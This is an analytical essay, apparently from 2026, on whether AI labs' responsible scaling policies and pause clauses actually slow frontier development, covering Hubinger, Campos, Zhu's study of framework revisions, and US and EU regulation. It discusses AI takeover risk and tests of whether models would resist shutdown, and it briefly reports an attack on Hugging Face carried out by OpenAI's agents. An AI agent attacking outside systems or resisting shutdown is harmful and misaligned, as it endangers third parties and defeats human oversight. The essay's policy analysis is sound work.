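A promise to halt can be valuable even if it never delays anything, just as fire insurance is valuable to people whose houses don't burn down. Suppose a company promises to halt for six months if its model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready, and there is a 10 percent chance of that happening. Suppose also that the company has an even chance of keeping its word and would never halt without the promise. On average, the promise then causes a halt of 0.1 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.3 months, or about nine days. But there is a 95 percent chance of no halt at all, so finding no delay in a single case is very little evidence about the promise's value.

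The value of this insurance depends mainly on the assumed 50% chance that the company would keep its promise, and a promise that has never been triggered provides no evidence for estimating that chance. Outsiders would have seen the same behavior so far whether the company meant every word or planned to abandon the rule as soon as it became expensive.

Rewriting a policy can therefore remove this insurance without changing the current pace of development. Much of the argument over Anthropic's February 2026 policy was about the loss of such insurance, in this case a promise about future, more dangerous models. Karnofsky replied to critics partly that the promise had never been as firm as people supposed, and partly that keeping it distorted the company's safety work every day by directing staff towards requirements they had little hope of meeting. Until a model reaches a trigger, this daily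 distortion is the main way the promise could affect a company's own speed.

Another reply to Karnofsky compared the old promise to nuclear deterrence. A country's threat to retaliate prevents a first strike only if others believe the country would retaliate even when doing so no longer helps. A believable promise to pause might similarly have discouraged other companies from racing, but a promise that managers keep only when they already want to pause cannot do this. Karnofsky doubts that a believable promise would have worked, because he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

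He also wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A policy could do all of this without delaying any model.

### Three claims that people run together

People who say a safety framework slowed AI development may mean that it contains a pause clause, that the company paused, or that capabilities arrived later than they would have without the framework. These claims need different evidence.

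Readers can check for a pause clause by reading the policy alone, but they must notice who is promising what. Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has a table that lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the recommendations. A strict requirement in the industry column is therefore not a promise by the company. The previous policy did bind Anthropic, but as Mowshowitz quotes it, the company could lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

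Showing that a company paused requires a record of which activity stopped, when it stopped and what would allow it to resume. A pause clause doesn't prove that a company paused. Managers can also halt work that no rule requires them to halt, so each halt that companies announced in 2025 and 2026 needs to be checked against the rules in force at the time.

The claim that development slowed requires an estimate of how it would otherwise have gone, and the claim can be true or false whether or not anyone paused. Even when all three claims are true of the same company, its pause clause may have had no effect, because its managers might have ordered the same halt without it.

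## The view that these policies are conditional pauses

In October 2023, when campaigners were calling for a pause in AI development, Hubinger argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that they should campaign for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) instead. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has in mind some condition that would end it, and wrote, "In that case, just advocate for that condition being baked into RSPs!" He sympathized with people who wanted a stop with no condition for resuming, but thought their demand unrealistic for now. He suggested that even they would do best to push for a policy whose thresholds are essentially impossible to meet.

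The argument depends on a sequence of events, which Hubinger offered as one way things could go well and not as a forecast:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet certain safety, alignment or security targets.
2. While models are still weak, capability tests do almost all the work, by showing that a model could not take over even if it tried.
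3. For models that might be able to take over, the policies state openly that nobody yet knows what test would show they are safe.
4. Governments see the system working and turn it into binding regulation.
5. Researchers develop tests based on understanding a model's internal workings, and governments make those tests compulsory.
6. A company with a model that might be able to take over either passes the tests or stays blocked, so it has to move resources from scaling into understanding its models.

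The gap in step 3 is deliberate. Hubinger thought researchers could already reliably measure what a model can do when it tries, provided they fine-tuned it and designed the tests carefully. They could not reliably measure what a model would choose to do, such as whether it would try to stop people from shutting it down.

He had several reasons for starting with companies. They had so far moved faster than governments. Governments also find it easy to act once most of an industry has accepted a standard and a few firms are ignoring it, because the obvious remedy is to make it compulsory. Early successes attract further support, and he drew on research showing that US presidents gain influence by passing laws instead of using it up. Companies will also give up profits they might make in future more readily than current profits, so it makes sense to ask for the strictest promises while the models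 they cover are still far away.

A promise that is easy to make because it concerns distant models becomes harder to keep as those models approach, and the company can then rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Hubinger's sequence therefore depends on governments acting after the promise is made but before it becomes hard to keep.

Hubinger also says more about how a pause ends than about how it begins. Someone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous can write a good condition for resuming work, but no company will adopt a policy that requires it to halt on the day the policy is published. That person and Hubinger could agree on every safety test and still disagree about whether work should continue until a model fails one.

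### Christiano and Karnofsky

Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre from which METR grew, took a similar position that month but stated his preference more explicitly. He thought good policies would reduce risk and make effective regulation more likely, but that a world united around reducing catastrophic risk could reduce it significantly further with a long, enforced, global pause on frontier development, including a moratorium on producing some kinds of computing hardware. He thought a single company or country could justify continuing development if it had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to increasing risk.

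Christiano estimated that a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. A commenter called this figure "wild" and argued that a few years' pause would not come close to solving the problem if making AI safe turned out to be very hard. Christiano answered that he was imagining international regulation, and that under very good rules the pause would last much longer if the problem proved harder. The standards would not have to classify every system correctly, but they would have to classify more than 90 percent of unsafe systems as unsafe.

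The two numbers are consistent, because if standards catch nine dangerous systems in ten and everyone halts whenever they do, about a tenth of the original risk remains. But that result depends mostly on everyone halting. After the exchange, the commenter put the likely reduction at around 1.25-fold. Starting from a 50 percent risk, Christiano's figure would leave 5 percent and the commenter's 40 percent. Christiano said his main worry was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out, so his tenfold figure is an estimate of what strictly enforced rules could do. We can infer little from it about the voluntary documents that companies have published.

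Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, went further than either. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. Regulation would halt general improvements in AI capabilities, expansion of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and work on algorithms that could contribute significantly to more capable models. Work would resume when it was clear how to advance a little further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would then stop again. He found it plausible that this cycle should last for decades.

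He supported responsible scaling policies anyway, as a compromise. Like METR, he hoped that people who disagreed about the dangers could agree on a conditional pause. He hoped that people who cared more about keeping the United States ahead could agree to one as well. People could also agree that certain conditions would justify a pause while believing that other conditions would too.

Karnofsky worried that governments might treat such policies as sufficient, or copy them into law and go no further. He expected regulation to be necessary and thought it should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves. He thought a moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good, even without international enforcement, if Congress passed it with broad public support. But he thought an executive order would be bad if it was patchily enforced, had no effect on hardware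 or algorithms, and would probably be reversed by the next president. By 2026 he no longer expected voluntary policies to produce significant unilateral slowdowns.

### The correction

At the start of 2025, a commenter reviewed Hubinger's post and found it mostly reasonable, but thought it should have said that voluntary promises were unlikely to make companies pause on their own until they reached a broadly reasonable level of safety. The commenter rejected the title's claim for voluntary policies, but said that "RSPs via (international) regulation are pauses done right" could be roughly correct.

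The commenter also thought the plan looked worse than it had in 2023. It seemed unlikely that 80 percent of companies would adopt reasonable policies soon enough. Even Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for its fourth safety level, well over a year after its first policy. Given the political climate, American law might not follow even if most companies had good policies. The European Union's AI Act came closest, but the commenter doubted the EU had enough leverage over technology companies to make it last.

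Hubinger replied that his post had emphasised regulation about as strongly as it could, since government action was part of the plan from the start. The commenter agreed that the post emphasised regulation but still thought the title implied something that wasn't quite right.

Hubinger is right about what he wrote, and his correction matters to anyone who cites the title as evidence that a company's own policy amounts to a pause. In his account, the company's promise is a first step, and the law enforces the pause. The correction also makes the view testable, because we can check whether companies adopted the policies, whether the policies contained the right terms, and whether governments made them binding.

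Only Anthropic had a policy when Hubinger wrote, and Stelling and colleagues later counted twelve. But most of the twelve use the wording "may consider", which is far weaker than a promise to stop until the company meets a target.

### Did the law follow?

Legislators took up the idea of a safety framework but adopted different parts of it. The part that matters here is any requirement that a company stop.

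California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The statute does not set the thresholds or require a halt when a model crosses one. A company that breaks a firm promise in its framework to stop could violate the law, but it may also amend the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

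New York's legislature came closer when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a real conditional halt on release, though not on training. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report serious incidents.

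The European code of practice contains a stop rule. A company that signs its safety chapter commits to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must first reduce them, and where necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model. This is very close to what Hubinger asked for. The rule's weak point is that the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it has to justify them to the regulator. Signing is also optional, and Meta declined. The AI Act, which underlies the code, lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a provider that refuses.

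So part of the prediction has come true in Europe, but very little of it has in the United States, where the leading companies are based. The American laws require companies to publish the frameworks they had been publishing voluntarily, but still let each company decide whether to stop.

The laws may not even bind companies to the policies under debate. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its responsible scaling policy. He reads this as a sign that the company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real". OpenAI also explains its legal compliance in a document separate from its Preparedness Framework. A company could have good reasons for the separation, since the laws require particular information in a particular form. But a law that enforces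 only the compliance document does little to enforce a promise to pause that appears only in the voluntary one.

### Rules that would bind everyone

In 2026 several groups proposed rules that would require companies to slow down. The AI Futures Project published the most detailed set in August, offering the US government four options and calling all of them tentative.

| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors would have to check |
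|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All of a company's compute goes to serving outside customers | That no frontier training takes place |
| Compute minimums | At least 70 percent of compute goes to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research with published results | How the company divides its compute |
| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may assist AI research | What the company uses each model for |
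| Risk cap | The company's operations must carry less than a 1 percent existential risk per month | The company's whole operation, as a matter of expert judgment |

The group would start with the pause, a stopgap that needs almost no preparation, then move to either the compute minimums or the lag, and eventually to the risk cap. It thinks the government might skip the pause if truly dangerous capabilities still seem far enough away.

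The publication requirement makes the 25 percent rule enforceable. An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because much research is both. If a company must publish the code and results, its competitors also get any capability gains, so it has little reason to disguise capability work as safety work. However, companies may keep their best methods out of the published work, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The group therefore suggests starting at around 5 percent and raising the minimum once the arrangement works. It credits Hubinger with inspiring the safety minimum.

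These minimums would leave 5 percent of compute for capability research, and the group assumes that the safety work would accidentally contribute the equivalent of another 5 percent. A rough estimate from Gan's equations is that cutting capability research from half of all compute to this effective 10 percent, from the start of his 18-month scenario, would delay its end by about ten months. If the safety work contributed nothing to capabilities, the delay would be about 15 months. This leakage would therefore shorten the delay by a third, which is why the publication rule matters.

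A nine-month lag would allow faster progress than the compute minimums at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, where the AI Futures Project most wants extra time. It would also have more effect the faster AI improves itself. People who doubt that AI systems will speed up research very much could accept the rule, since they would expect it to cause little delay.

The risk cap comes closest to a responsible scaling policy, because it restricts a company only when its work is dangerous. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk, and the government would enforce the limit. The 1 percent figure comes from the group's example of an 18-month takeoff period, which at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group supposes that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead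 of China. Divided among three companies over 18 months, a 40 percent risk comes to roughly 1 percent a month for each company. But slower development would lengthen the period, and if it lasted 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

The group admits that even 1 percent is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group also warns that companies would put pressure on assessors, and that a hostile government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a firm it disliked. Fixed compute shares would be harder to abuse this way. But they would also slow companies whose safeguards were ready, so a government that chose them would give up the idea that development should halt only when it becomes dangerous.

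### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His second essay, on 30 November, set out five principles for a law covering frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them as follows:

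- Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, on the model of banking supervision.
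- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that the law could instead limit how much computing power companies devote to capabilities, but Amodei prefers thresholds.

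Although Amodei calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, that preference puts him close to Hubinger's 2023 position. A regulator that blocks a training run until the company improves its safeguards has imposed a conditional pause. Amodei rejects only a general pause, one that applies regardless of safeguards. He also accepts the point of the 2025 correction. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

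The waiting period is the only one of the five principles that includes a number, and Anthropic has begun a version of its own. Anthropic's wait lasts 14 days, much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 60-day and 14-day waits in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

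Both delays are longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new model, but they are still short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had written of gaining an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not achieve that. Their result comes from one modelling exercise, and regulators could lengthen the wait. Still, it suggests that most of any substantial slowdown would have to come from the power to block training.

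A waiting rule also needs a start date that companies can't manipulate. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights) of each version of a model. For a set number of days, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. Wang would let training continue during the wait, partly because developers would submit fewer versions for testing if it were blocked, and partly because algorithms would keep improving anyway and allow a jump afterwards.

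A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a statement. OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

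This has the same outline as Hubinger's plan. It even makes progress depend on being able to monitor what a model is doing, though that is a less demanding test than understanding how the model works inside. But the statement doesn't specify a threshold or an enforcer, or propose a law. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI wants shared standards because it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. This is an argument for binding rules, and voluntary standards would address it only if companies could verify that their rivals were following them.

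Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned.

### The position in Washington

The federal government has so far chosen voluntary measures. In June, Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing for the gravest risks compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The White House and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting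 AI incidents, but Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow development.

States have therefore led on regulation, and Washington is still arguing over whether federal law should override them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, but his company's lobbying has made some people doubt this. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News writes that a senior Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state ones.

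If Congress overrode state laws and required companies only to publish frameworks, it would prevent voluntary promises from becoming binding pauses, at least for some years. Hubinger's sequence would be largely complete if Congress instead gave a regulator the powers in Amodei's second and fifth principles.

### What would confirm or refute the view

The nearest test of this view is in Europe, where a stop rule already exists. If a company that has signed the code finds that a model fails the criteria it gave the regulator, and holds the model back until its safeguards improve, that would be a conditional pause of the kind Hubinger described. Outsiders could compare the decision with criteria written beforehand. If companies instead loosen their criteria whenever a model is about to fail them, and the regulator accepts the changes, the rule won't cause pauses in practice.

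A new American law with a power to halt training would be strong evidence that conditional pauses are politically possible. It would not by itself show that company policies led to it, because legislators might act in response to accidents, such as the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The law's content would help to distinguish these explanations. Company policies would have had some influence on a law that adopted thresholds and tests developed under them, but much less on a flat limit on computing power.

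The timing is the hardest part of the prediction to meet. Hubinger's plan requires governments to have binding rules in place before companies build models that could escape human control. Anthropic has already declared that it has met its threshold for AI systems that greatly accelerate AI research. That capability is among those that most worry supporters of these policies, though it isn't the same as being able to take over. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a company that reaches it to stop.

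## The view that these policies permit companies to continue

In its first responsible scaling policy, Anthropic wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models, but rather to safely enable their use". Critics take this literally and see such a policy as a permit that a company writes for itself. They say it lists the conditions under which work may continue, and that work does continue under nearly all of them.

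The later versions support this reading. The March version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) let the company continue if a model fell well short of every capability threshold, or if it crossed one and the matching safeguards were in place. If they weren't, the company could approve interim measures and keep using the model, but it could not train equally capable models until its security was good enough. Anthropic promised to withdraw a model or delete its weights only if interim measures failed, and added that this "should rarely be necessary".

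Anthropic also chose the thresholds, ran the tests and could change the rules. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether a model was far enough below a threshold. The company would also follow their judgment where the wording was ambiguous. The board had to approve changes to the policy and had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about them.

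In this period, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was safely below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Critics sometimes say that scaling continues unless someone shows that a model is dangerous, which is therefore wrong about Anthropic. This requirement led the company to activate its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, in May 2025, after tests suggested that its new model, Claude Opus 4, might help novices make biological weapons. The company had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. The critics' stronger objection is that Anthropic itself judged whether its models were below the thresholds.

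### Campos's critique

Siméon Campos argued this at length in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (October 2023), written when he was working on AI standards in European and international bodies. He objected that companies had not stated how much risk is acceptable, a step on which the rest of risk management depends. Operators in other dangerous industries do this first. They then look for everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely each failure is, and improve the system until the estimate falls below the limit. For example, American regulators require reactor designs to have a theoretical rate of core damage of no more than once in 10,000 years. Campos estimates that the rate for the best plants now running is about once in a million years.

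AI companies started instead with tests for particular abilities. Suppose a company sets its limit at a model that lets most people with a life sciences degree make a biological weapon. Campos asks why the limit is "most", and whether a model that helped only a tenth of them would be acceptable. Nobody can answer without first deciding how many deaths are tolerable, and at what probability. *Responsible Scaling*, in which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, also recommends that companies define verifiable risk thresholds.

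Campos also asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew how likely a model at Anthropic's third safety level was to cause human extinction. Some put the chance above 1 percent a year, and the highest answer was 5 percent. These numbers deserve little weight because the poll was informal and he chose the respondents. The lack of a catastrophe since May 2025 doesn't refute them, though, because even at 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the nineteen months to December 2026 would be about 92 percent. He proposed a better test, in which an independent body would pick forecasters and risk experts with no conflict of interest and have them assess such models by a public method.

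Campos's sharpest criticism is of METR's exception for a developer that thinks letting its rivals lead would be too dangerous. He calls it the "white knight clause" and thinks it destroys the commitment, because every company believes it is one of the responsible ones. He wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all argue that they need to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would argue that they keep AI from concentrating power.

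Some campaigners for an outright halt were harsher and called the policies safety-washing, because a company could keep scaling for as long as its own staff and trustees judged the danger low enough. They also accused safety researchers of promoting a plan that let development continue while privately wanting it to stop. Whether or not that was true of others, it doesn't fit Karnofsky, who wrote openly that same month that he would pause at once if it were up to him.

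Defenders reasonably answer the demand for numbers by pointing out that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so a stated risk of one in a million would be mostly invention. Campos replies that nuclear engineers were in much the same position in the 1970s and learned to estimate risk by doing it. Two years after that reply, AI companies had made little progress. Stelling and colleagues, including Campos, scored all twelve developers below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

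### Whether the policies speed development up

Some also argue that safety frameworks speed companies up, making the attributable delay negative. A framework might attract researchers who would not join a careless company, reassure investors and customers, and persuade politicians that they don't need to legislate.

A policy that brought in modestly more compute could make up for the time lost to a public pause. By Gan's equations, a company with 10 percent more research compute throughout would finish on time despite a six-week halt at the start.

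The only evidence about staff is the anecdotal claim, which Karnofsky partly accepted, that people made career decisions because of Anthropic's promise to pause. The effect on AI development would also depend on where those people would otherwise have worked. A researcher who chooses Anthropic over a rival speeds up one company and slows the other, while one who would otherwise have left the field adds to the total work on frontier AI.

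Whether these policies help companies raise money is harder to test, since investors have reason to back a company with good models whatever its safety policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". In the March 2025 version of its policy, it promised to prepare procedures for pausing but said nothing about finances. The huge compute agreements it has since signed would make a long pause very expensive. This suggests that a company can find a pause harder to afford as it grows, but it doesn't show that the policy brought in money.

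Trust is a more plausible route, because Anthropic did advertise the promise. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement on the British government's proposals, the company called its commitment to pause perhaps "the most notable aspect" of its policy. Campos thought the policies allowed companies to oversell and underdeliver, and he wanted to rename them "Voluntary Safety Commitments". The timing favours the company, which gains any extra trust when it publishes a promise but bears the burden of a halt only when a model triggers one. Anthropic rewrote its promise while, by its leaders' own forecast, the most burdensome halt was still ahead. But nobody has measured how much the promise raised anyone's trust, or what the company did with that trust.

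The effect on regulation has the most evidence, and that evidence is mixed. Campos predicted that companies would promote a weak version of the policies, and that policymakers would accept it because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. The laws in California and New York, which let companies write their own rules, are close to what he feared. But the European stop rule builds on the same frameworks, so frameworks don't prevent lawmakers from going further. To blame the frameworks for the weaker American laws, one would have to show that legislators would have passed stronger laws if no company had published a framework, when they might have passed none.

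Christiano replied directly to the general charge in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He argued that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduce risk, because they create urgency around important protections and make a pause more likely if those protections come too slowly. He did not think they could replace regulation. Karnofsky's later account of how Anthropic built its classifiers supports the claim about urgency. It doesn't settle whether the policies speed up or slow down AI development, since a policy could get safeguards built sooner and also help the company grow. Acceleration is therefore possible but unmeasured, as is most of the delay that supporters hope for.

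### What companies change when they revise

Much of the critics' case depends on how companies use their power to revise their own policies. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with whatever each company published about its changes. Seven of the twelve had issued at least two labelled versions.

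Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 instances of a commitment, which meant any statement binding the company to a practice, whether it "must" do something or only "may". Each one received a code: kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or newly added. A change counted as material if it altered one of these:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or trigger
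- who has to act
- how strongly the company is bound
- what the company discloses
- what follows from a test result

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The share was 94 percent in OpenAI's 2025 revision and 82 percent in Anthropic's first major revision, but 38 percent in Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision.

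The 75 percent figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added, a third of them in a single revision by Meta. If these are included, weakenings and removals make up about 48 percent of all material changes. Zhu also counted any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, but excluding those changes lowers the 75 percent only to 70 percent.

The study also tested whether a reader could learn from the company's own account that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. xAI published no account of any of its revisions. For the other companies, 64 percent of material changes failed this test, and 30 percent failed a lenient version that only required the company to name the kind of commitment that changed. OpenAI, for example, said in 2023 that it would keep enabling external research and government access. The next version replaced this with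 a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

This matters for whether the policies slow development, because critics can penalize a company for loosening a rule only if they notice. On the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings were unidentified, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the rates were almost the same. So companies usually said that something had changed in the relevant area, but were vaguer about it when they were loosening a rule.

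Most of these changes had nothing to do with stopping. Only 60 of about 480 material changes concerned what a company must do after a test result, and another 69 concerned triggers and thresholds. Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts the same as a lost promise to halt. Two revisions that do bear on stopping show how much the details matter:

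- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. It replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates" and told readers that it had sharpened its definitions. Without a number, the company has more room to decide that a model hasn't crossed.
- Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and announced the change. But both versions allow release once Meta has reduced the risk to a moderate level. The new wording sounds much more permissive, and might not change a single decision.

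The exception that Campos disliked also spread. Since 2025 OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind may now consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors when deciding whether to release it.

Some of Zhu's figures are more reliable than others. A Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding, and other Claude models checked samples of it. Zhu, who had designed the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested, reviewed the disputed cases, and no other person coded independently. The models agreed closely on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On the difficult cases in one sample, their agreement with Zhu's codes was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect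 and 0 is chance, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

The rechecking also changed some results more than others. The share of weakenings went from 77 to 75 percent and the strict figure from 67 to 64, but the lenient figure fell from 53 to 30. So the finding that companies mostly loosen existing commitments looks fairly solid, but another careful reader might get a quite different number for changes that companies never mentioned at all.

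### Anthropic's pause clause from 2023 to 2025

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to scale faster than it could follow the matching safety procedures. It would also test for dangerous abilities every three months and each time effective compute, which combines raw computing power with improvements in method, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that just missed triggering one test could then grow only fourfold before the next, reaching two thirds of the danger level.

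If a test triggered before the security measures were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and work out whether the test had been too strict. If it had, the company could write new tests, update the policy and resume. Otherwise, training stayed halted until the company had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. Even the strictest version of the policy thus let the company set aside a test result and resume training, but only by changing the policy in public.

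Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) no longer contained the general promise made a year earlier. Under the new policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't implement immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It could do this with interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were "faster or simpler to implement", such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network.

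Anthropic's March 2025 policy kept a narrower pause. The company would monitor a new model's capabilities during pretraining, and if they matched or exceeded those of a model that needed ASL-3 security, it would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It could then continue training even if its safeguards against misuse weren't ready. That part was not a retreat, because its 2023 policy had also tied training to security and release to protection against misuse.

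Other changes made a halt less likely. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, saying the science of evaluations was too immature to show how big a buffer it needed. It also doubled the interval for retesting models improved after pretraining, from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. Finally, it widened its exception for rivals. The 2023 text allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By March 2025, the exception applied if any rival at the frontier was dangerously careless.

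Zhu classes the loss of the general pause promise as a weakening that Anthropic did not announce. In the October 2024 changelog, Anthropic describes itself as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It could defend that description by arguing that if interim measures give the same assurance, the public is no less safe and the company has only found a quicker way to meet its own standard. But a company that can use a quick substitute is less likely to have to stop, whether or not the substitute is adequate, so Zhu's classification is right on the question of speed.

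Anthropic kept the pretraining clause in version 2.2, in May 2025, but narrowed the security standard that the clause refers to. The February 2026 rewrite replaced the pretraining clause with the clauses about competitors.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The order mattered because a company can't notice a model approaching a level that it hasn't described. If Anthropic found signs that a model was approaching a level before the protections for that level were ready, it would have to pause training.

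Anthropic dropped this promise on 31 March 2025. It explained in the changelog that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that Anthropic had released a model it classed as risky without meeting its own requirement. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", pointed to the new system of October 2024, and denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, since changes need the board's approval. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered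 tests for early warning signs, and that these were still missing.

Lovely also had to correct his account of how quiet the change had been. Anthropic didn't flag it in the main version history on its website, but did flag it in a marked-up copy linked from the same page and stated it plainly in the changelog printed in the March policy. So "quietly" is fair in the sense that the company drew little attention to the change, though it did not hide it.

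A reader argued more narrowly that Anthropic might not have technically broken its 2023 promise, because it applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, without concluding that the model needed them. But the promise applied as soon as the ASL-3 tests gave a warning, which is a much lower bar than such a conclusion. A stronger defence is that Anthropic had withdrawn the promise before the release, following its published procedure. The withdrawal is what worries critics most, because the company removed a condition on further training shortly before it would probably have had to meet it.

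It is unclear how much time dropping the condition saved. Writing the missing tests might have taken a few specialists several weeks, or no time if they had drafts ready, and other teams could have kept preparing the next model meanwhile. The episode is good evidence that a company can drop a written condition as it comes due, but it does little to show that Opus 4 or its successors were released any earlier.

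### What weaker text means for speed

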